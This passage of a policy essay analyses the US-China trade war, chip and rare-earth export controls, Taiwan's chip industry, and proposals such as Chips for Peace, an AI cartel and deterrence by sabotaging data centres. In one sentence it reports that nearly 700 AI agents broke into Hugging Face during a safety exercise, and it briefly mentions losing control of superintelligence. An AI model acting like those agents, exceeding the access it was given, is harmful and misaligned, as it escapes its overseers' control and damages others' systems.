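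| **August–October 2023** | Extends the limits to chips designed to fall just below them | Requires licences for exports of gallium and germanium |
| **December 2024** | Restricts more chip technology | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| **April 2025** | Raises tariffs sharply | Controls exports of seven rare earths |
| **October 2025** | Threatens another 100 per cent tariff | Widens its rare-earth controls |
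| **November 2025** | Suspends its newest measures under a truce | Does the same |
| **January 2026** | Allows some sales of Nvidia's H200 chip | Discourages its companies from buying it |
| **June 2026** | Adds to its list of Chinese military companies | Restricts exports to ten American organisations |
| **November 2026** | Requires licences for advanced chips going to five more countries, and plans a 20 per cent tariff | Prolongs the pause in its mineral ban, and controls exports of some robots |

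China's rules of October 2025 copied the American method. A foreign company would have needed Beijing's permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Three weeks later Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, in which Chinese pressure won concessions, at least on tariffs.

The truce now runs until 10 January 2027, but it is weak. Taiwan's *United Daily News* (2026) reports a think tank's estimate that Chinese rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75 per cent in the year after Busan. It also reports that the American Treasury secretary complained in early November that China was not keeping its promises. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back*, the ten organisations that China restricted in June include MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. These companies are trying to give America its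 own supply, so China was using its control over rare-earth supply partly to stop others from developing alternatives.

Still, each government has held back from its harshest measures. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced the licence rule for five more countries, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. But on 24 November the ministry extended the pause in its mineral ban by two months. It could have retaliated by letting the pause lapse. A researcher at the ministry told The Straits Times, in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, that China was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted. According to the same article, Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027.

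Interdependence has restrained the trade war, but neither government has offered chips or minerals in return for fewer missiles. Each uses export controls to slow the other's weapons programmes. Even during the truce, China bans exports of gallium and similar materials to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). Such controls might slow an arms race without any agreement, as CoCom tried to do in the Cold War, but they also give the rival a reason to develop its own supply.

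### The Fragmentation Paradox

Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, ask whether the United States would be safer if it bought less from China. They use the model that they later adapted for Russia and Ukraine, in which the chance of peace rises with the square of the two countries' combined losses from a war. Decoupling (deliberately reducing economic ties with a rival) changes both the chance of peace and the price of it. On average, the country with more to lose concedes half the difference:

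American concession = (C_US − C_China) / 2

C_US and C_China are the shares of consumption each country would lose in a war. If the result is negative, China makes the concession.

To estimate these losses, the three economists use data for 1995 to 2020 to simulate a conventional war that cuts each country's output by 13 per cent and disrupts its trade. They leave out deaths. America's estimated loss peaked in 2014 at 14.4 per cent of consumption, with only about 1.3 points coming from trade and the rest from war damage.

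In the mid-1990s China had more to lose and conceded the equivalent of 0.2 per cent of American consumption. As Americans bought more Chinese goods, the concession disappeared by 2015. A tariff could bring it back by making the United States less dependent on Chinese goods, but it would also reduce the losses from a war.

Suppose each country would lose 14.4 per cent, which is just enough to make peace certain, and neither concedes anything. Now suppose a tariff lowers America's loss to 14 per cent and China's to 14.2. China concedes 0.1 per cent, but the chance of peace drops to (28.2 / 28.8)², or about 96 per cent. By the model's formulas, a war would cost the United States about 3.3 per cent of consumption on average. The extra 4 per cent risk of war therefore costs it about 0.14 per cent, which is more than the 0.1 per cent it gains from China's concession.

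Mayer and colleagues find the same result in their main simulation. If the United States cared only about consumption in peacetime, its best tariff on Chinese goods would be 13 per cent, because a large buyer can push down the prices it pays. When they include the risk of war, the best tariff falls to 8 per cent. It returns to 13 per cent only if a dispute has less than a 60 per cent chance of ending peacefully, since a country that expects a war gains more by reducing what it would lose in one. The 20 per cent tariff that the United States announced in November is well above both figures.

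The direction of the model's predicted effect is more believable than its numbers. The hidden-information parameter was chosen so that peace was exactly certain in 2018, so the model cannot show how dangerous the relationship was. Wars in the model cause an average loss of only around 3.5 per cent of consumption, because the leaders who fail to settle are those who privately expect to lose little or even to gain. A loss that small is hard to reconcile with a war between two nuclear powers. The model also assumes that other countries stay neutral, which Japan and Taiwan could hardly do.

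The main results are about war, but in one extension the better-armed country receives a larger concession in peacetime, as in the bargaining model. Both governments therefore still have a reason to arm.

### Decoupling as a deterrent

Damien Besancenot and Radu Vranceanu (2026) think decoupling can prevent a war. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* summarises their model, in which one superpower may seize a disputed territory and the other must decide whether to resist. If the two economies are closely tied, resistance is so expensive that the defender will probably accept a bad compromise. An attacker who knows this is more likely to attack. The defender makes its threat to fight believable by cutting trade beforehand.

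Suppose the defender values the territory at 12, and would lose 6 by fighting and another 10 in trade. Resisting would lose it 16, more than the territory is worth, so it gives in. If it cuts the trade to 5 beforehand, it would lose only 11 by resisting, so it will fight. The attacker expects this and doesn't attack, and the defender has given up 5 in trade to keep territory worth 12. If the trade were worth 30, the defender would have to give up more than 24 of it before resisting became worthwhile, which is more than the territory is worth. If there were hardly any trade to begin with, the attacker would lose so little by fighting that it might attack anyway. Decoupling therefore deters an attack only when the two economies are moderately integrated.

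Even then it can fail if the attacker doesn't know how much the defender cares about the territory. A defender that would not fight may cut trade to look as if it would. The attacker can't tell whether the defender is bluffing, and a small change in the attacker's beliefs can lead to war.

The two models reach different conclusions mainly because they address different dangers. Mayer and colleagues worry that negotiations will fail because both leaders hold out for more, whereas Besancenot and Vranceanu worry about an attack that nobody resists. If China doubts that the United States would fight for Taiwan, cutting trade might help. If China already expects a fight and both sides overrate their chances, cutting trade removes a reason for caution. By Copeland's theory, cutting trade would also be dangerous if it convinced Beijing that its trade prospects would worsen further.

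American tariffs are a poor way to signal to Beijing that the United States would defend Taiwan, because Washington has also imposed them on Japan and Europe and has given trade deficits as the reason. Allowing sales of the H200 chip partway through the process must have made the signal even less clear.

Hostility reduces trade even when no government plans to decouple. In *Bilateral Conflict Risk and Trade*, Aizenman, Desbordes and Saadaoui (2026) use a database of news events to separate four kinds of hostility between pairs of countries: fighting, military posturing, disputes involving sanctions, and ordinary diplomatic quarrels. Fighting and sanctions disputes reduced trade substantially, and retaliation added to the losses over several months. Diplomatic quarrels, the most common kind, had no effect on trade. Aizenman et al. estimate that worsening relations over the past decade have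 put about $334 billion of trade at risk. Half of that is trade between the United States and China, equal to about a quarter of what the two countries traded in 2022.

They also find that governments have increasingly used economic pressure instead of military confrontation. This may be good news about war, but it doesn't show whether those governments have stopped buying weapons.

### Taiwan's chip factories

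A war between the two powers would most likely start over Taiwan. China claims the island, and the United States sells it arms without promising to defend it. TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, most of them in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese call the industry a silicon shield, because a war that stopped the factories would hurt almost everyone. Bloomberg's economists estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output.

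The shield deters China only if attacking Taiwan would hurt China's economy, and American policy has reduced that harm. China can't legally buy the best AI chips that TSMC makes, so a war would not deprive it of them. It would still lose the older chips in its phones and cars, and much of its export trade, but American AI companies would probably suffer more.

An occupier could not run TSMC's factories for long, because they need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and engineers who might flee or refuse to work. This makes capturing them a weaker reason to invade than some people think. Angell made much the same argument about banks. China might instead want to destroy the factories or stop their exports. A government that feared losing an AI race could decide that a world without TSMC's chips was better than one in which only its rival had them. In the bargaining model, this is the commitment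 problem, and it gets worse the more decisive each side thinks AI will be.

None of this explains much of China's policy so far. China shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1954 and 1958, before TSMC was founded in 1987. Its reasons for wanting Taiwan are political. It also has good reasons unrelated to chips to delay an invasion, since its army would have to cross about 130 km of sea and might then have to fight the United States.

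New factories abroad will change these calculations slowly. TSMC already makes advanced chips in Arizona. It plans to invest $165 billion there and eventually to locate about 30 per cent of its most advanced capacity in the state. Even then, if a war stopped production in Taiwan, the world would lose about 70 per cent of that capacity. The Arizona plants also depend on engineers and suppliers in Taiwan.

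Moving chip production out of Taiwan means the United States would lose less if China took the island, so it has less reason to defend it. But the United States would also lose less by fighting, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Besancenot and Vranceanu's argument covers only the second effect. Taiwan's government seems to worry about the first, since it wants TSMC to keep its newest production methods at home.

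Taiwan has also become less dependent on China. The share of its exports that goes to the mainland and Hong Kong fell from about 44 per cent in 2020 to under 32 per cent in 2024. Like Ukraine after 2014, Taiwan may concede less because it has less trade to lose. All of these arguments concern war. The shield has had no visible effect on arming, since both China and Taiwan have kept buying weapons.

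### Selling chips to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, then about 18 months behind the company's best chip, to approved Chinese customers. Under the rule published in January 2026, American officials consider each application individually instead of presuming they will refuse it. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, buyers must pass checks, and shipments to China can't exceed half of what American customers receive. The government also collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing.

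American officials approved nearly 900,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD for export to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Head Topics. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that a commerce official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived. By then the obstacle was largely Beijing, which wanted its companies to use Chinese chips. In August it let in the first deliveries under its own import licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that each company had an allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of it outside the mainland.

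Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and had not yet been allowed into the mainland.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that the United States should sell chips to China. He wants AI around the world to run on American technology, and he told a podcast in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", as Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports. Others who favor sales add that bans give Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market. If they are right, selling keeps China dependent on American chips, which gives it more to lose from a dispute.

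Critics reply that the chips would speed up China's military modernisation and shrink the American lead in AI. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, opened a hearing on 3 December by saying, "Losing this race is not an option" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). In the club model, a politician who believes this sees a very large prize for winning, so no likely gain from trade would persuade him to hold back.

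Both sides overstate their case. Beijing saw the dependence that Huang describes and turned most of the chips away, much as Hirschman's later work would predict. Selling might have kept China dependent in 2021, before the controls led it to expect a cut-off, but Washington can't easily restore China's trust in American supply now. The military argument for limits is strong in principle, since the same chips can train a chatbot or a system that picks targets. But an army needs far fewer chips than a country's internet companies do, and smugglers could probably supply them. Huang told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Limits on sales therefore do more to slow China's AI industry than to keep chips from its army.

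A chip is also a poor tool for keeping a rival dependent, because it goes on working for years after the seller cuts off supply. Renting out computing power gives the supplier more control, because the owner of a data centre can end access in a day and can sometimes see what the customer is doing. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected China to rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power abroad by the end of 2027 and to get another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The November rule is meant to stop the renting by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. If American officials enforce it, they will slow Chinese AI developers but give up the supply they could most easily have threatened to cut off later. They may have judged that waiting was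 riskier, since a company can keep a model it has trained on rented chips.

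## Clubs to restrain AI competition

American chip controls slow AI development in China but don't reward China for restraint. Some writers on AI policy propose adding a reward through a club whose members would get chips only while they kept to agreed limits. Nobody has set up such a club, so the evidence consists of economic models, proposals and some looser arrangements, and it concerns AI development much more than war.

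### What the rivals are racing for

"AI race" can mean any of three contests. Armed forces want AI for drones, targeting and planning. Governments want their own economies to profit first. A few companies are competing to build the most capable general model. Many of them hope to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could match people at most economically valuable work.

The military contest comes closest to an arms race. An analyst quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* thinks China's army wants AI so that it can decide and act faster than its opponents. In September the American secretary of war announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd's *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (2026).

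"Arms race" may be the wrong name for the other two contests. The competition over models is partly an arms race and partly ordinary business. Companies build models to sell them, and would probably continue if their foreign rivals disappeared. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare AI to electricity, which changed factories and armies without itself being a weapon (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the American research centres RAND and Perry World House). But a model that writes software for a bank can also look for security flaws in an enemy's networks, and the US government already treats Chinese progress in general models as a military matter.

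A club would have to decide which part of AI competition to restrain. A limit on missiles costs weapons makers some sales, but a limit on training new models could cost the whole economy the income those models would have generated. President Trump says he is open to regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". If a government expects to gain more from racing than from everyone holding back, it is not in a prisoner's dilemma, and a club would have to compensate it for accepting a limit.

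### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus designed the best-known club of this kind for climate change. His paper *Climate Clubs* (2015) starts from the problem of free-riding. Suppose that cutting emissions costs a country $40 and brings the world $100 in benefits, of which the country gets $5. The country would lose $35 by cutting, so it leaves the cuts to others.

In Nordhaus's scheme, members adopt a common carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Suppose joining would cost a country between 20 and 40 a year, and its exporters bear the whole tariff. If it sells members goods worth 1,000 a year, a 4 per cent tariff costs it 40, so joining is cheaper than staying out. If only half of its customers have joined, the tariff costs it 20 and it stays out. The club therefore needs several large importers from the start.

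Nordhaus found that without penalties, only coalitions that cut emissions very little can be stable, but that small tariffs on outsiders can hold a large coalition together. Peterson's *Climate Club*, an entry in a climate contest, gives Nordhaus's figures as a carbon price of up to $50 a ton, supported by a 4 per cent tariff. Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, uses a later model to estimate that a club could achieve 33 to 68 per cent of what an ideal worldwide carbon price would, while taxing imports for the carbon used to make them would achieve only 3.4 per cent. The club's tariff is a much bigger threat because it applies to all of a country's exports, not just to the carbon used to make goods such as steel.

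Governments have mostly tried the weaker method. The European Union began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement and a few other goods in January 2026. The G7 countries founded a Climate Club in December 2022, but it puts no tariff on outsiders. The Niskanen Center's *Potential Challenges to a Climate Club* warns that members would struggle to agree on a carbon price, which may be one reason for this caution. The nearest success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted trade with outsiders in chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country eventually joined. Companies had found substitutes for most of these chemicals, so joining cost little.

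A club for AI faces a harder problem than a climate club because a country that holds back alone may fear that its rivals will gain power over it, whereas burning coal gives a country no power over those that have stopped. Tariffs of the size Nordhaus considered are also small compared with what governments expect to gain from AI. China's goods exports to the United States, the EU, Japan and South Korea came to about 7 per cent of its GDP in 2024. A 4 per cent tariff on all of them would cost China at most 0.3 per cent of GDP, and the United States already charges a higher tariff for other reasons.

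### Chips for Peace

The fullest proposal for an AI club would withhold chips instead of charging tariffs. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies found a club open to most states willing to accept its rules. Members would commit to holding their own AI developers to common safety standards, sharing the benefits of AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and keeping dangerous systems, and the chips needed to build them, away from non-members.

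O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, points out that the United States and its allies supply more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. A central body would write the club's standards, and each member would turn them into its own law. Visiting experts, other members and intelligence services would look for breaches. A state that broke the rules could be expelled and so lose access to the most advanced hardware and software.

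He suggests letting poorer members choose from benefits such as cheap access to advanced models, help in adapting them, reserved computing power, training and cash. He also warns that a state might leave the club and keep what it had received. Online access to a model is therefore much safer to give than a copy of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because a supplier can end access in a day but can't take back the copy.

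The club condition is easiest to meet for states that matter least to the race. A poor country may gain a lot from cheap AI and has no realistic chance of building the best model, so the offer could easily persuade it to join. China has much more to gain from racing and would start outside the club. O'Keefe compares the scheme's early form to CoCom, the Western export-control committee of the Cold War. He accepts that the club would be much weaker without China if China succeeds in making its own advanced chips.

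### Sharing the winnings

If states promised each other a share of their gains from AI, that would also make winning the race less valuable and losing it less frightening. The promise could resemble the "windfall clause" that O'Keefe and several colleagues proposed in 2020, under which AI companies would commit in advance to give away part of any enormous profits.

In the club model's harshest case, a state that arms alone gets 10 and one that is left behind gets −5. A state then holds back only if the expected penalty for arming exceeds 7, whether or not its rival arms. If the winner must give 3 to the loser, arming alone yields 7 and being left behind yields −2, so the expected penalty only has to exceed 4 in both cases.

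However, the loser would have to trust the winner to pay just when it could no longer force payment. The strategist Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that rewards work best when they continue over time and depend on good behaviour. He mentions joint development by American and Chinese companies, and a stranger idea that the United States might deliberately leave its data centres open to attack so that China could punish it for breaking its word. Mueller acknowledges that this would be hard to arrange, partly because private companies own most of the data centres.

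### The AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe would not try to limit how much AI anyone builds. They think such a treaty would fail because civilian and military AI are hard to tell apart and AI is deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors would have to examine code, data and plans that reveal far more than whether a state is cheating. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, learn little about a country's conventional forces when they visit its power stations.

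One proposal is a cartel of leading states and companies that would require military AI to be distinguishable from civilian AI. Members might put a digital watermark in military systems, run them on special chips and separate networks, and make their decisions open to audit. Rockets show how policy can create such differences. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved long-range missiles into remote underground silos, while space rockets stayed above ground.

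States that accepted the rules would become eligible for military AI and security guarantees from members. These benefits might persuade a small ally, but they would not restrain the two main rivals, since neither would buy its military AI from the other or rely on the other's protection. The rivals would have to want the rules even without these benefits. Vaynman and Volpe believe they do, because each would rather see what the other is building.

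An AI cartel has a less encouraging precedent in the Nuclear Suppliers Group than its proponents suggest. The group barred India from sensitive nuclear trade but exempted the country in 2008, even though India kept its bombs. Even a successful AI cartel would let both sides arm as fast as they liked. But it would make the race easier to watch, which could calm exaggerated fears and perhaps make limits possible later.

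### The diffusion rule and Pax Silica

In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the short-lived Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted most of the world into tiers by access to advanced American chips. Eighteen close allies could buy the chips almost freely. About 120 other countries faced limits, typically around 50,000 chips each over several years, although a government could double its limit by agreeing to American security terms. China, Russia and other states under American arms embargoes could expect to be refused.

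The rule attached conditions to a valuable benefit, but they were about protecting chips and keeping them from China. A favoured ally could train any model it liked. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It complained that the rule burdened American firms and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. That same week, Trump visited the Gulf and announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Because the offer had lasted only four months, a government considering giving up a weapons project in return for chips would have reason to doubt that a similar offer would last.

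Trump's own group, Pax Silica, began in December 2025, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. It aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips and other goods that AI needs. By June 2026 it had more than 20 supporters, including Germany, the Netherlands and Argentina. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) also lists $50 million in American aid and a "Pax Pass" to move important goods faster.

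On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants in Pax Silica signed a declaration in San Francisco. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces its opening, which commits them to protecting sensitive technology and reducing "excessive dependencies". They plan five working groups on subjects such as supply chains and security, but none on limiting what members build. The next day Washington announced that advanced chips going to Singapore, one of the ten signatories, would need a licence, so belonging to Pax Silica evidently does not guarantee access to chips.

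| | Chips for Peace | AI cartel | Diffusion rule | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members** | The United States, its allies and other willing states | Leading AI states and companies | The United States and 18 allies, with about 120 countries in a lower tier | The United States and more than 20 supporters |
| **Benefit** | Chips, models and aid | Military AI, guarantees and market access | Advanced chips | Some aid and easier trade in AI supplies |
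| **Condition** | Safety rules, sharing and export controls | Recognisable military AI | Security rules and export controls | Cooperation on supply chains and protecting technology |
| **Penalty** | Expulsion and loss of chips | Exclusion | Smaller limits or no licence | None announced |
| **China** | Outside at first | Probably inside | Outside | Outside |
| **Status** | Proposal | Proposal | Withdrawn | Active |

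A club that leaves out the main rival may intensify the arms race, as a one-sided trade agreement does in Sellak and Chang's model. Pax Silica, which leaves out China, also encourages its members to depend less on outside suppliers, so China has less trade to lose.

The best argument for an exclusive club is that a comfortable lead gives its members time to make their systems safe. If they are three years ahead, they can spend one year on safety and still be in front. But that works only if they use the time that way, and the American government does not plan to. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, regards a continued American lead as the best defence against Chinese models.

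### How large is the prize?

The club condition depends on what a state expects to gain by breaking the rules. Trump considers that gain very large. After meeting Xi, he said that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's term for AI, "super intelligence".

James Fearon, whose bargaining model the first section used, thinks such claims are exaggerated. In his paper for the collection, he argues that even AGI could not reliably find and destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal. The attacker could not rehearse the operation realistically, and the defender could use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect important systems from outside networks. AGI would not provide a perfect defence against nuclear attack either, so a winner with a far larger economy and better conventional forces still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed loser.

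If Fearon is right, winning the AI race would bring a large but not decisive advantage. But as Mueller stresses, governments act on what they believe, so a false belief that a rival is about to win could intensify the race as much as a true one. Mueller therefore advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do in war, though companies looking for investors have a strong incentive to oversell it.

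Vaynman and Volpe concede that their cartel could work only if no state could keep a secret lead for long, cheating brought limited gains, and the rules did not expose company secrets. But a race is also less dangerous under those conditions, so the cartel is easiest to build when states need it least.

### Detection and expulsion

Training an advanced model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and Scharre (2024), in *Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think*, argues that governments can control access to them. Large data centres are also hard to hide from satellites. But satellite images do not show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, or whether someone has found a training method that needs fewer chips.

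O'Keefe proposes monitoring companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Some researchers also want chips to contain devices that could prove how an owner had used the chips without revealing the details. O'Keefe says nobody yet knows how well these devices would resist a determined government.

Suppose that the club has a 60 per cent chance of catching a cheat, and that its members then have a 50 per cent chance of agreeing to expel it, so the chance of punishment is 30 per cent. If the expected penalty must exceed 1, the benefit must exceed about 3.3, slightly more than mutual restraint is worth in the model. If the prize raises the required penalty to 7, the benefit must exceed 23.

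Expulsion may also take effect too late. Suppose a country buys the same number of chips every year and uses each one for five years. Six months after its suppliers cut it off, nine tenths of its chips are still working. It would gradually fall behind members that kept buying, but it could finish a project that was nearly complete. Suppliers could avoid this delay by renting out computing power instead of selling chips.

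AI might also make punishment less painful. A state with very capable models could use them to design its own chips, find substitutes for imported materials and replace foreign software. If it expected to replace half of what the club could withhold, the threat would be only half as strong. The threat would be weakest if the forbidden project succeeded. But dependence on foreign AI could make punishment more painful. A country whose hospitals, banks and factories ran on a foreign supplier's models would suffer badly if that supplier cut it off, at least until it found another supplier.

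### Companies and governments

Most of the organisations training advanced models are companies, so a penalty aimed at a state may barely affect them. Suppose that breaking a limit earns a laboratory 20 and costs its country 100 in lost chips, of which the laboratory bears 5. The laboratory still profits unless its government fines it more than 15. O'Keefe fears that governments would be lenient with their national champions, or build advanced systems themselves.

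Companies sometimes support restrictions. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts trade in certain chemicals with states that haven't joined. The American chemical industry stood to lose $600 million a year if the United States stayed out, so it favoured joining. This is a rare case of a trade penalty helping an arms agreement. But the United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so the treaty that the industry helped to secure required little of the armed forces.

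Chipmakers have the opposite interest, because they lose customers when the club expels a member. Nvidia would probably resist any rule that could suddenly close a market as large as China's.

The best argument for an AI club is that it would have few participants to watch. A handful of companies control the supply of advanced chips, and only a few laboratories can afford the largest training runs. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is "probably many years behind". If so, access to foreign chips should remain valuable to China for some time. The club could start with limits that the United States and China both want anyway.

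However, a club needs a benefit that it can withdraw quickly, and a rival will not want to depend on such a benefit. China's reluctance to buy the H200 suggests this. China could make its rare earths conditional in the same way, so that it and the United States could each punish the other. But both are already trying to end their dependence, so a club between them would have less to offer every year. For these two main rivals, the case against a club is stronger than the case for it, though a club could work for everyone else.

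### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and China are talking about AI, but neither has offered the other anything in return for restraint. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that after Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* lists a $30 billion tariff-reduction arrangement among the results of the same summit, but the tariff cuts did not depend on any limit on AI.

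The warning channel addresses a real danger. In July, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. If a similar incident hit a Chinese hospital, Beijing might mistake it for an American attack. An expert quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* points out that both governments would first need laws requiring their own companies to report such accidents. They would also have to agree on how serious an incident must be to require a warning.

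On 10 November Bessent said the United States and China expected to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release (HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. It would also be hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer studied an AI's recommendation or approved it without review. Press reports from the days after Shenzhen describe the leaders' understanding but no separate round of the AI dialogue.

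Neither leader presented the agreement as an end to the race. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition". The rule requiring licences for chips sent to five more countries took effect on the day of the meeting. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department helped write that rule.

A narrower agreement has better prospects. Fearon's main worry about AGI is that it could help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction. Neither government gains if a terrorist gets a biological weapon, so both might accept limits here without a reward. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover such weapons and AI agents that nobody can control.

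### Calls to slow down from the laboratories

Some of the companies in the race say it is going too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination within the industry on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

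Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested a few days later that the industry did not need to slow down together. In November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in an essay that people could lose control of superintelligence. He wrote that researchers would have to leave the "default path".

We would expect these appeals from companies in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer a slower race but would lose customers and staff by slowing down alone. They can't easily agree to slow down together, because an agreement between competitors to delay products could break competition law. A government could permit such an agreement, or set one pace for all its companies by law, but it would then worry about foreign companies bound by neither.

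### An international authority or deterrence

A binding international authority would remove that worry if it could enforce its rules on everyone. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect and restrict the largest superintelligence projects. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to be lethal, have since drafted a treaty that would ban training runs above a set size and monitor large collections of chips.

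Such an authority would protect states that held back, which a club doesn't promise to do. But it would face the same difficulties as the Baruch Plan, since some state has to submit to inspection first, and a great power could still throw the inspectors out. Neither main rival has offered to accept such an authority. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, but that is much less than letting foreigners close a Chinese data centre. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it.

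Deterrence needs no agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that any state trying to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. They think fear of sabotage could hold every state back, much as fear of retaliation deters states from using nuclear weapons.

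Mueller's paper shows how this could go wrong. A state can threaten severe retaliation for an air raid, but the threat is hardly credible when a few servers fail and nobody can prove why. The state that is behind in AI may even welcome an exchange of sabotage, because the leading state has more to lose. A government that expects an attack on its data centres may also attack first.

All three approaches need a way to monitor a rival's data centres, and all will sometimes misjudge what is happening there. A club's mistakes are easier to repair. If the club wrongly accuses a state, that state loses its chip deliveries until the members admit their error. Under deterrence, a wrongly accused state may lose the data centre itself and start a war in response.
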